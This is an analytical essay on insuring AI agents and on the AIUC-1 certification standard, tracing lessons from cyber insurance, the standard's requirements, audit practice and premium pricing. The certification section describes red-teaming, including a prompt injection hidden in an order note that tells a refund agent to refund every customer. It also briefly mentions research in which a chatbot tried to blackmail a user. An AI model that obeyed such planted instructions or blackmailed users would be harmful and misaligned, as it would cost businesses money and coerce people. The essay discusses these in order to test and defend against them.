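In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to make the cyber insurance market grow. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, officials and insurers hoped that insurance companies would learn from claims which safeguards worked and give discounts to clients who installed them. They also hoped insurers would revise their terms every year, much faster than a regulator could. Kvist makes nearly the same argument about AI agents.

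The cyber insurance market grew, but the rest mostly didn't happen. The best evidence on the early years is Woods and Moore's 2019 paper, *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* It draws on interviews with nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and on earlier studies, including one of 235 filings that cyber insurers made to US regulators and another of 70 claims. Nine is a small sample, but the filings don't depend on what anyone chose to tell an interviewer.

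Insurers asked applicants about security, but one of the earlier studies found that application forms collected only rudimentary technical information and that brokers for large clients often got underwriters to accept a meeting or phone call instead. Some questions went unanswered. Information security played no part in 45% of the pricing formulas filed with US regulators. Some insurers gave discounts for good security, but one underwriter said that keeping good logs wouldn't earn a client a 10% discount.

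Policies also rarely required basic precautions. In one exceptional case, an insurer refused to pay Cottage Health because the hospital operator had left factory-default settings in place and had not installed security updates, contrary to what it said in its application. The common reaction was that Cottage should have negotiated those terms out of its policy. Woods and Moore concluded that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance". Insurers did well at providing help after an attack, and all nine underwriters believed this help reduced losses.

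### Why cyber insurers asked for so little

Companies usually buy cyber insurance through a broker, and brokers sent applicants to the insurers with the least demanding forms. Insurers that asked harder questions lost business, so standards fell across the market. Brokers typically earn a percentage of the premium, which gives them little reason to find a client a cheaper policy with stricter conditions. Several underwriters told Woods and Moore they wanted a market with less supply so they could start making demands of applicants.

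Discounts were also too small to change companies' behavior much. Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year for cover and a better login system would cost it $100,000 a year. Even a generous 20% discount would save it only $10,000. If the system is worth buying, it's because it protects the company from losses the policy doesn't cover, and the company had that reason to buy it even without the discount.

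Insurers could in principle have a better reason than any one client to pay for safeguards. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that a fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it, and that an insurer covering the whole neighbourhood benefits from all of that protection. Computer security is similar, since a hacker who gets into one company can often use it to reach others. But none of the nine underwriters mentioned this, and an insurer with a small share of the market would have little reason to care, since most of the neighbours are other insurers' clients.

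The loss data were poor as well. US states required companies to report thefts of personal data, starting with California's law of 2002, but companies generally didn't have to disclose other attacks. Congress didn't pass a wider reporting law until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that most early cyber policies covered little except data breaches because insurers had at least some figures for those. Insurers also didn't share their claims data with each other. Most were open to the idea, but the few that saw their records as a competitive advantage tended to hold most of the data.

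An insurer could learn little even from its own claims. After a breach, it often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Written findings about what went wrong can help someone who sues the client, so the lawyers sometimes don't want investigators to record or share them. The insurer may then not know which safeguards the client had in place when the attack happened. Trout, who works for AIUC and is replying to Schwarcz and Wolff, concedes this point and adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from telling even the client what they found. Liability therefore gives the insurer a reason to hide how harm happened as well as to prevent it. This is a serious problem for the incentive flywheel, which relies on insurers learning from claims what the standard missed.

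### Multi-factor authentication

Kvist's favourite example from cyber insurance is multi-factor authentication, in which a user confirms a login with a second proof, such as a code on a phone. When insurers began to require it, companies that had put it off installed it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives the same account, crediting insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making the practice standard.

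Insurers' demands seem to have become serious somewhat later. Ransomware claims, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Insurers hadn't expected this, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods argues that ransomware ended the years in which insurers with the lowest standards and prices won business, and made room for insurers that could price risk accurately and push clients towards better security. His change of view is more persuasive because he had found so little to praise in 2019. Trout reports that insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that monitors computers for intruders, and that they scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, as they once did.

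Schwarcz and Wolff are less impressed. They say most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry, and that a questionnaire can't show whether a safeguard works. A company may truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication even though it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts, which are the kind attackers look for.

These accounts are compatible, because an insurer can refuse applicants who lack a basic safeguard while charging everyone it accepts much the same price. Kvist's example therefore supports a modest version of his argument, that insurers raise the minimum standard after losing enough money. It gives less support to the idea that they reward each further improvement. It also doesn't show how many attacks the requirement prevented, because software companies and security agencies were recommending the same safeguard.

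### Moral hazard and the right comparison

Suppose a company without insurance spends $100,000 a year on security. It buys a policy, relaxes and cuts its spending to $60,000. The insurer then insists on better safeguards, which raise the spending to $90,000. The insurer can truthfully say that it made its client spend 50% more on security, but the company is still less careful than it was before it bought the policy.

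Everyone in the legal dispute over insurers as regulators agrees that insurers try to limit moral hazard. Much of the disagreement is over how often they do more than that and leave people safer than they would have been without insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this outcome a net regulatory effect. He lists Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz among the doubters, who point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

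Ben-Shahar and Logue argue, by contrast, that insurers can improve safety. They use economic reasoning and examples from several kinds of insurance, so their work explains how insurers could improve safety more than it measures how much they have. They argue that a premium works like a tax on danger. A regulator has to require a sprinkler everywhere or nowhere, whereas an insurer can offer a discount and let each owner decide whether the sprinkler is worth it. Insurers also know more than most of their clients about which precautions work. Some car insurers gave 20% discounts for a hidden tracking device that helps police recover stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so it protects other people's cars too, and an owner deciding alone would undervalue it.

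Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who get hurt at work, is a better example of insurance improving safety than any of Kvist's three. Premiums depend on an employer's own accident record, and the Cato Institute article cites evidence that this improved safety, especially at larger firms. Trout adds that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law had clearly made employers responsible and insurers had sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces. Better machinery must account for part of that drop. Still, insurers had plenty of accident data and could charge dangerous employers more. Employers also couldn't easily drop their coverage, because the states had made them pay for injuries regardless of fault and required them to insure.

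Based on the history of cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help AI companies limit their liability, perhaps with lawyers and symbolic safeguards, without making the products much safer. An analogy can't prove this, and cyber insurance may have been an unusually bad case, since its insurers face intelligent attackers who change tactics. But most of the specific obstacles Schwarcz and Wolff name also apply to AI.

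Trout replies, in part, that crude prices can still help. Even if a premium doesn't reflect a company's precautions, it rises as the company deploys more AI. This makes reckless expansion more expensive, but it makes careful expansion more expensive by the same amount. Kvist promises that safer companies will grow faster than their rivals, which requires insurers to be able to tell which companies are safer.

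### Which of the conditions hold for AI agents

The precedents suggest that insurers improve safety when they can measure a hazard and see the losses it causes, and when last year's experience still applies this year. It also helps if insurers share the cost of research and the law supports them.

| Condition | Fire and electrical goods | Cars | Cyber insurance | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
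| Measurable hazard | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Partly |
| Good loss data | Yes, fires are hard to hide | Yes | Mainly for data breaches | No, with a few exceptions |
| Stable technology | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| Pooled research funding | Yes | Yes | Very little | Not yet |
| Support from the law | Building and wiring rules | Safety and seat-belt laws | Some reporting laws | Little so far |

Measurement is the most promising of these for AIUC. Trout notes that red teaming a live AI system is cheap, whereas nobody can stage a meltdown to test a nuclear plant. A tester can attack an agent thousands of times and count the failures, but the failure rate covers only attacks the tester thought of. And while a carpenter measuring a nine-inch wall knew what the wall was for, Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on which AI safeguards work, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

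AI insurers have less loss data than cyber insurers had. Companies don't have to report most AI failures, and the victim of an attack may never learn that the attacker used AI. AI products also change faster than the buildings that early insurers covered. A brick house that passed its survey in 1752 was much the same ten years later, while a developer can replace the model inside a certified agent in an afternoon. AIUC's quarterly revisions should keep the standard fairly current, but claims from last year's agents still won't be a good guide to next year's.

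Insurers have not yet pooled money for AI safety research as they did for Underwriters Laboratories and the Highway Safety Institute. AIUC is a venture-backed company competing with other start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. A developer who dislikes one company's conditions can go to another, as the tree owners of Philadelphia did. Insurers could agree on a common minimum, but Woods and Moore think jointly enforcing a standard would probably break competition law. Trout is more hopeful, because the US McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much federal antitrust law so long as they don't organise a boycott.

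For now, many insurers are declining to cover AI risks. CSIS cites a report that by April 2026 state insurance regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. When the Contributionship stopped insuring wooden houses, owners knew that a brick house would qualify. A blanket AI exclusion gives developers no similar standard to meet, because it applies to careful and careless products alike.

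The conditions do hold for some AI products. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to build reliable models of self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count. For years, a few insurers have also sold performance guarantees for narrow AI systems. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day is fairly similar, since an insurer could count its mistakes within weeks and see what each one cost. An agent free to take on unfamiliar tasks across a company's whole network poses risks much closer to those that cyber insurers failed to handle for two decades.

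## What AIUC-1 requires and how an agent is certified

Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC-1 lists the concerns that slow companies' adoption of AI agents. For each one, it sets out what an agent's maker should do, in enough detail for an outside auditor to check. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC included the full text in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

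| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Test significant changes before releasing them |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent the agent from inventing facts |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each significant change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks |

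Under these requirements, AIUC lists about 180 more specific steps. It words nearly two thirds as things a company should do and the rest as things a company may do. AIUC keeps the authoritative list of what is mandatory in an online registry.

AIUC-1's requirements vary with what an agent can do. An agent that only writes text must meet different requirements from one that can run code and browse the web, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author belongs to AIUC's consortium of advisers.

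At least five of the 51 requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for a person to review and giving users a way to pause or stop the agent. An agent can therefore be certified even if nobody reviews its riskiest outputs, although its maker must have a plan for containing a serious failure. AIUC probably made these requirements optional for a commercial reason, since customers pay for an agent's independence, but as a result an insurer can't tell from the certificate alone how closely people supervise the agent.

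AIUC-1 also sets no maximum failure rate for certification. Kvist said the standard is "a lot around disclosure" because a hospital and a retailer will accept different risks, and that this focus made most of it easy to agree on. A bank can learn from the certificate that somebody has tested the agent and that its maker has certain safeguards, but it must read the report behind the certificate to find out how often the agent fails.

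### What counts as evidence

Requirement D003 deals with tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to other software, such as a payment system. A company must keep these calls from "executing unauthorized actions, accessing restricted information, or making decisions beyond their intended scope." AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts a refund it has no authority to make. To satisfy the requirement, the company can show an auditor:

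- the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools
- the limits on how many transactions it can make or how large they can be
- the records of its past tool calls

A rule that a person must approve sensitive actions is an optional supplementary control. Requirement D004 calls for an outside tester to try to push the agent past its limits at least every three months. The two requirements work well together because a limit that looks sound in the settings may still fail when somebody attacks it.

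Requirement D001 is to prevent hallucinated outputs. The main evidence is a groundedness filter, which compares the agent's answers with the documents it should rely on. A company can also have the agent cite its sources and label answers it is unsure of. D002 requires an outside tester to check for hallucinations every quarter.

Requirement E003 also calls for a plan for hallucinations that cost customers a substantial amount of money. In it, the company must name who is in charge and explain how it will tell customers and limit the damage. If Air Canada's chatbot had gone through this process, a tester would have tried to make it invent a discount, and the airline would have decided in advance who should correct the mistake.

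The evidence is thinner for the two requirements on society. F002 requires companies to "implement or document guardrails" against using an agent to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The basic evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so a start-up that builds on one of Anthropic's models can submit Anthropic's results.

This is a sensible division of labour, since a small maker of customer-service software can't run bioweapons tests. But it means accepting the kind of self-assessment that Kvist criticises elsewhere. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, tells buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society areas, because documents alone can satisfy some of those requirements. Even Resilient Cyber, which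 strongly favours the standard, calls the safety area "incredibly opaque and subjective" and the society area one of the more aspirational parts.

### The quarterly revisions

In the first quarter of 2026 AIUC merged two requirements into others. One was about recording approvals of system changes, and the other was about sharing transparency reports. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a catalogue entry for the January 2026 version, gives a total of 49 requirements. The total has since gone back up to 51. A comparison with Resilient Cyber's description of an earlier version suggests that both additions are especially relevant to coding agents.

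The first of these, A008, is to prevent leaks of passwords, access keys and other secrets. For example, a coding agent may need a key to reach a company's database, and the maker must keep the agent from writing that key into a program that other people can read. Under the second, B010, makers should guard against common security weaknesses in the code itself and check that any software package the agent recommends exists. If an agent invents a package name, an attacker can publish malicious software under that name and wait for programmers to install it.

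The second-quarter revision focused on connections between agents and outside software, according to *AIUC-1*, an entry in an online wiki on AI security. It covered the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools and data. Under the July text, makers must restrict agents to approved MCP servers and check the identity of whatever connects to them. Monitoring a tool for changes after its initial approval is optional, even though a harmless tool could later become dangerous.

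For voice agents, AIUC-1 calls for a notice that the caller is dealing with AI, such as an announcement at the start of the call. The agent must also be able to disclose that it is an AI if the caller asks.

Frequent revision keeps the standard current but makes certificates harder to compare. A company that passed its annual audit in August 2025 could still hold a valid certificate in July 2026, after AIUC had revised the text several times. AIUC recommends that financial institutions state in their own assurance records which version of the criteria an assessor used, and buyers should look for the same information in an AIUC-1 report.

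### How a customer-service agent gets its certificate

Suppose a start-up sells retailers an agent that answers shoppers' questions, looks up their orders and issues refunds. A large retailer asks to see the agent's AIUC-1 report before signing a contract.

AIUC begins with a gap analysis, before the start-up has committed to anything. It compares the start-up's public documents with the standard, then goes through the requirements with the start-up row by row. Kvist said AIUC can do this within 24 hours. The analysis produces an estimate of the work needed and a price. Kvist broadly agreed when Labenz suggested that prices start in five figures and rise to six for larger products.

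The amount of work varies widely. Dattani said AIUC's largest customer, which has thousands of employees, needed only a few hours from its security team, mainly to collect evidence. The smallest had two or three employees when AIUC began working with it, and AIUC had to help it install the safeguards.

The start-up and the assessors then agree on which agent the certificate will cover. Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, says in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest ones.

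Reviewers next examine the start-up's policies and code. They would check that refunds have a limit and that one retailer's agent can't retrieve another retailer's orders. They would also look for a plan for who takes charge if the agent starts giving money away.

AIUC draws its test scenarios from a database of incidents. Some are real failures, such as the Air Canada case, and others come from research, including experiments in which a chatbot tried to blackmail a user. AIUC sorts the incidents by type of harm and method of attack, and adds new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.

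For this agent, a tester might pose as a furious shopper who demands a refund after the deadline. The tester might also hide an instruction in an order note telling the agent to refund every customer. This is a prompt injection, an attack that puts commands in material the agent reads.

Suppose 50 of 200 attacks succeed. The start-up installs a better filter and lowers the refund limit, and AIUC tests the agent again. Kvist said AIUC runs a few rounds of tests each time it audits a product. The auditor then assesses the evidence against the standard, and AIUC issues a certificate that lasts one year. Schellman says the whole process takes most organisations around four to eight weeks.

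AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, adding scenarios based on recent incidents and research. At the end of the year, it decides whether to recertify the agent. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### What the auditor does and what AIUC does

The auditor examines the evidence, judges whether the company meets the requirements and writes the audit report. AIUC conducts the technical tests, reviews the assessment materials and issues the certificate.

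Auditors describe their relationship with the client differently. Schellman says AIUC's staff find the gaps and help the client close them, while Schellman's own staff only assess the result and give no advice. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, describes a more collaborative process in its *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, in which it helps the client identify gaps and later evaluates the evidence. The British standards body BSI offers an "Operational Controls Audit", which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

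The auditor's independence therefore gives a retailer less reassurance than it might expect. A retailer probably cares most about whether the agent resists attacks and gives correct answers, and AIUC tests this itself. AIUC also wrote the standard and arranges the insurance, so its tests would be more convincing if another organisation repeated some of them.

### What a 90% improvement is worth

In November 2025, Kvist said that agents failed up to 25% of the time on some attacks and that repairs often cut failure rates by 90%. AIUC has not published a dataset behind these figures. It would help to know how many agents they cover and, more importantly, whether AIUC repeated the same attacks after the repairs or tried new ones. A start-up that has seen the 50 successful attacks can block those 50 without making its agent much safer against new ones.

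Research has found that defences tuned to known attacks can fail once attackers adapt to them. Labenz raised this with Kvist, citing a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others in which human testers got past every defence tested.

Even if the 90% reduction holds for new attacks, its value depends on whether the agent faces honest customers or determined criminals. If honest customers' questions lead to 100 wrong refunds a month, a 90% cut leaves 10, which is an excellent result. A criminal can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the previous ones:

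| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one success | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, before repairs | About 8 | More than 99% |
| 2.5%, after repairs | About 91 | About 40% |

The repairs make the criminal's job about 11 times longer, but they don't stop a criminal willing to make 91 attempts. They help much more if the agent also blocks an account after a few suspicious messages. AIUC-1 calls for limits on excessive queries and alerts for suspected attacks, so an auditor should consider these safeguards together with the failure rate. A criminal with many accounts could still get around the limits.

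Labenz also asked how AIUC knows when to stop testing. Kvist said this is a judgement call, as it is in cybersecurity, where anyone can breach any system with enough effort. In practice, he said, it depends on how much assurance customers want and will pay for. He expects good audits to become cheaper as AI improves, but thinks the number of possible attacks will probably grow.

This answer is reasonable for the retailer, which loses money on bad refunds and so can decide whether another round of testing is worth the price. It is less satisfactory for shoppers whose addresses the agent might leak, because they have no say in how much testing the retailer or the start-up pays for.

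### Who has passed, and who helped write the standard

ElevenLabs is the clearest example of a certified company. Its voice agents had the certificate by February 2026, when AIUC announced their insurance policy.

In the November 2025 interview, Kvist listed Ada and Intercom, which make customer-service agents, as technical contributors to the standard, along with the coding company Cognition and the image-generation company Recraft. He didn't say that these companies were certified at the time.

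Kvist said AIUC met with "more than 500 folks" at businesses that use AI agents, including security leaders and chief lawyers, to find out what worried them. The figure is not a count of people who reviewed or endorsed the finished text.

Smaller groups contribute to the quarterly revisions. Dattani named researchers at Stanford and the University of Illinois, firms that test AI systems or build safeguards for them, and a consortium of security and risk leaders from large companies. JPMorgan Chase takes part, and he said Anthropic's deputy head of information security was deeply involved.

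The companies that AIUC certifies also suggest changes to the standard. They know which safeguards work in practice, so AIUC has good reason to listen to them. But they benefit from requirements that they already meet and their competitors don't. The corporate buyers in the consortium provide some balance, because they want protection from bad products. Nobody in these groups clearly represents the shoppers and other members of the public whom an agent might harm.

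### How it compares with other frameworks

AIUC-1 overlaps with three better-known frameworks. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SOC 2, the auditors' report on software suppliers, isn't specific to AI. The comparison below mostly follows Zeltser.

| Framework | What it covers | What a company can obtain | Whose authority it rests on |
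|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | The safeguards and behaviour of a particular agent | A certificate for one year, with quarterly tests | AIUC, which accredits the auditors itself |
| SOC 2 | A supplier's general controls, including data protection | An auditor's report | The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body |
| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certificate | Accredited certification bodies |
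| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance on managing AI risks | No direct certification | A US government agency |

AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that centres on attacking a specific agent to see what it does. Resilient Cyber gives an example of the difference. A SOC 2 auditor may check that a supplier keeps its customers' data separate in its infrastructure, but the agent could still mix up two customers' information in its answers. AIUC-1 has a requirement meant to prevent that.

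AIUC-1's quarterly tests also suit agents better than an annual audit would, since their makers may add tools or change models several times a year.

The standard's weakness is its limited authority. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality standards, calls it an "attempt" at a standard and warns that one small company is behind it. Zeltser likewise points out that the label "standard" rests on AIUC's own word. Underwriters Laboratories also began as a small private venture, but a buyer still shouldn't treat AIUC's accreditation of an auditor as equivalent to accreditation by an outside body.

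Zeltser suggests asking a supplier for ISO 42001 certification as well as AIUC-1, because the frameworks can complement one another. A company may have excellent policies for managing AI and still sell an agent that is vulnerable to a simple prompt injection, or it may sell a robust agent but have no sound process for deciding where to use it.

### What exactly the certificate covers

Zeltser identifies two gaps in the scope of AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", and the company seeking certification decides which of its products to submit and has discretion over which tools, data and uses the assessment covers.

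The 51 requirements attached to AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board do not define an AI agent. This is fairly easy to fix, because AIUC proposed a definition in the same submission. It defined an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and, with some autonomy, can "select, sequence, and execute actions".

The gap probably does little harm when a company certifies a simple chatbot as an agent, as long as the tests fit what the chatbot can do. It could matter more in a contract or insurance policy, where the two sides might disagree about whether a product that failed was an agent.

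The choice of scope is the more serious problem. Suppose the start-up has one agent that answers questions about opening hours and another that issues refunds. It could certify the first and display the certificate on its home page, where a hurried buyer might assume it covers both. It could also certify the refund agent with a limit of $50 and then sell a version with a limit of $5,000. A supplier can narrow the scope of a SOC 2 report in much the same way, but an agent's risk depends so heavily on what it can access that a narrow scope can leave out most of the danger.

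Zeltser also notes that the company chooses its auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, and promises of a "fast and easy" audit have hurt the credibility of SOC 2 reports. AIUC could limit this by withdrawing accreditation from careless auditors, but a company can still look for the least demanding accredited auditor.

AIUC accepts much of the concern about scope. It told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificates don't by themselves show that an AI system is set up properly at the bank using it. It recommended that banks assess the whole working system, including its tools, permissions and limits, and said that no certificate guarantees safety or relieves a bank of responsibility. The advice is sound, but it leaves buyers with more work than the comparison with SOC 2 might suggest.

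In November 2025, Kvist said AIUC was experimenting with a possible remedy, which was to certify an agent for a particular customer using that customer's own policies and environment. A retailer that wanted its agent to issue refunds of up to $5,000 would get an agent tested at that limit. This would cost more than a general certificate, but Kvist said agent makers are willing to pay when it wins them a contract.

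Even a precise scope can go out of date. If the start-up replaces the model inside its certified refund agent two weeks after a quarterly test, AIUC-1 requires it to test the new version itself and have a named person approve the change. The July requirements don't call for an outside test until the next quarterly one, so for up to about eleven weeks the retailer would rely on the start-up's own judgement that the new model is safe.

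## How AI failures are priced and insured without a loss history

A company whose AI agent causes a loss will probably look first to insurance it bought for other reasons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers' exposure to AI agents is concentrated in four kinds of policy. Cyber insurance pays for break-ins and outages, and errors and omissions (E&O) insurance for mistakes in a firm's services. General liability insurance pays for injuries and damage to others, and directors' and officers' insurance for claims against a company's managers. Most of these policies don't mention AI, so any cover they give for it is implicit, or "silent".

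The report was published in July 2026, with Trout as lead author. Kvist and Dattani are among its 37 authors, along with people from OpenAI, Anthropic, the insurer QBE and the insurance broker Aon. Only Trout endorses every claim in the report, so it is a better guide to the company's thinking than to Kvist's own views.

Silent cover makes up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to an estimate from March 2026. PYMNTS attributed the estimate to AIUC, but the report's source is an Aon fact sheet. The figure can only be rough, because many portfolio managers "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks", according to an industry article quoted in the report.

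The industry figures who called the report's warnings overblown sales talk have a point about motive. It applies to Aon as well as AIUC, because Aon makes money by placing insurance of all kinds. But their objection applies more to the size of the exposure than to the share that is silent. Policies that mention AI are so new that most cover is probably still silent, though total exposure could still be modest as long as most agents do low-stakes work.

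Silent cover can suit a policyholder, but the insurer's old price may no longer match the risk. Suppose an accounting firm's E&O premium is based on its number of staff. If its new AI agent makes half as many mistakes per tax return but prepares ten times as many returns, the insurer covers five times as many mistakes for the same premium.

### The precedent of silent cyber

Insurers had the same trouble with hacking. Many older policies neither included nor excluded cyber losses, and courts spent years deciding who had to pay. According to the report, most of that litigation concerned property and related types of insurance, not cyber policies.

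The best-known dispute followed NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, because Western governments blamed the Russian military for the attack. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, which settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024.

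Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. Stewarts says that most cyber policies now exclude state-sponsored attacks, following bulletins from Lloyd's of London in 2022 and 2024. The law firm Fenwick says AI is following the same path from silent cover to exclusions and separate policies, but faster and with less agreement among insurers. It also warns that insurers often narrow their AI cover by changing a definition or adding a question to the application form, so a client that searches its renewal papers for the words "AI exclusion" could miss the change.

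### New exclusions and specialist policies

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for much of the US market, wrote the general liability exclusions that took effect in January 2026. The lead form, CG 40 47, removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims that AI causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*

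ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. The definition covers both an image generator and an agent that moves money, although the agent can do much more damage. It works for excluding AI altogether, but an insurer that wants to cover AI needs to distinguish between such systems.

W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have gone further and filed exclusions of their own. Some large insurers have asked regulators to approve "absolute" exclusions for directors' and officers' and E&O policies. These exclusions rule out any claim that results from using AI in any form. They would matter far more to an accounting firm than CG 40 47, because its clients are much more likely to sue over a wrong tax return than over a bodily injury.

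Cyber insurers have mostly moved in the opposite direction. Many now confirm in writing that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. But a policy may set a lower limit for AI claims. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover that might collect only $500,000 for an AI claim.

Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that some insurers, including CFC, are adding explicit AI cover to existing technology, professional and cyber policies. A few specialists sell separate AI policies with limits of up to $50 million. The report calls current products expensive, scarce and often narrow, and says the largest companies will need limits ten to a hundred times higher. Munich Re's head of AI insurance, quoted in the report, predicts that exclusions will create "repurchase demand", meaning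 companies will pay to get back cover they used to have.

Rising litigation could add to that demand. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites research by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The increase is so large partly because there was very little generative AI to sue over in 2021. Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance, helped produce the research. The number of lawsuits also doesn't show how many succeeded or what they cost, which insurers most need to know.

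### Air Canada's chatbot

The standard example of a small AI loss began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

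An airline doesn't need insurance against a loss of C$812. It might need insurance if its chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 10,000 passengers and the airline owed each of them C$650, a total of C$6.5 million. An insurer pricing this risk has to know how often the chatbot gives a wrong answer, how many people ask and what each mistake costs.

CG 40 47 would have made little difference to Moffatt's claim, because general liability insurance doesn't usually pay for a customer's purely financial loss. The exclusion would matter more for a claim like Wolf River Electric's against Google, since US general liability policies usually cover defamation together with advertising injury.

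### From test results to a premium

Dattani proposes pricing AI insurance from test results. Tests measure how often a system fails, and insurers estimate how much each failure would cost. They can base many of these estimates on similar human mistakes, because a leaked customer file does much the same damage whether an employee or an AI agent leaked it.

The July report uses performance evaluations to estimate how often losses will happen and red teaming to estimate how large they could be. A performance evaluation gives the agent its normal work and counts how often it gets something wrong. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to see how badly it can fail, for example by finding the most sensitive file they can get it to reveal. Red teaming can also measure how often attacks succeed, as AIUC's own tests do.

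The report combines these estimates in a simple formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of one failure, probability is the chance of a failure each time somebody uses the agent, and exposure is the number of uses per year. Multiplying the three gives the expected yearly loss. The next three terms adjust that figure for the agent's design, its industry and the risk that many clients suffer losses at once.

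Suppose a retailer's agent handles one million conversations a year, and in 0.1% of them, or 1,000, someone tries to cheat it. If 2% of those attempts succeed and each success costs $500, the retailer can expect 20 losses a year, totaling $10,000.

Suppose the insurer takes 10% off the $10,000 for good safeguards, then adds 50% because the agent handles payments, then adds 20% for the risk of simultaneous losses. The result is $16,200, and a 10% profit margin brings the premium to $18,000. The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses, which could be large, since certification alone can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

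The three adjustments account for $6,200 of the premium, and in a new market they rest largely on judgement. The report recommends that insurers offer substantial discounts for good safeguards. According to the report, nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25%. Under its proposal, an AI agent whose design keeps its instructions separate from the material it reads would get a larger discount than one with a filter that only looks for suspicious wording, because a clever attacker can often get past the filter.

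### The numbers that testing doesn't supply

In the retailer's case, red teaming measures the 2% success rate. It doesn't measure the 0.1% of conversations that are hostile, because a tester is hostile every time. Changing one number at a time shows how much this matters:

| Assumption changed | Hostile conversations | Successful attacks | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | $10,000 |
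| Success rate is 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 | $1,000 |
| Hostile share is 1% | 10,000 | 200 | $100,000 |
| Each success costs $5,000 | 1,000 | 20 | $100,000 |

If the estimate of the hostile share is off by a factor of ten, the premium will be too, however carefully the tester measured the 2% success rate. If the true share is 1%, the insurer collects $18,000 and pays out $100,000 in an average year. The hostile share can also change quickly, because someone may post a working trick online and thousands of people may try it that weekend. Better safeguards probably lower the hostile share as well as the success rate, because cheats lose interest when their attempts fail.

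Wrong answers to honest customers, like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt, may cost more than attacks. If the retailer's agent gives a costly wrong answer in 0.01% of its 999,000 conversations with honest customers, it makes about 100 mistakes. At $500 each, these cost about $50,000, five times the expected loss from attacks.

A failure rate that low is hard to measure. Suppose a tester runs 5,000 realistic conversations and finds no costly mistakes. The true rate could still be 0.06%, because an agent with that rate would pass the same test about one time in 20. Over a year, that rate would mean about 600 mistakes and a loss of $300,000, so the test result is consistent with an expected annual loss anywhere from nothing to about that amount.

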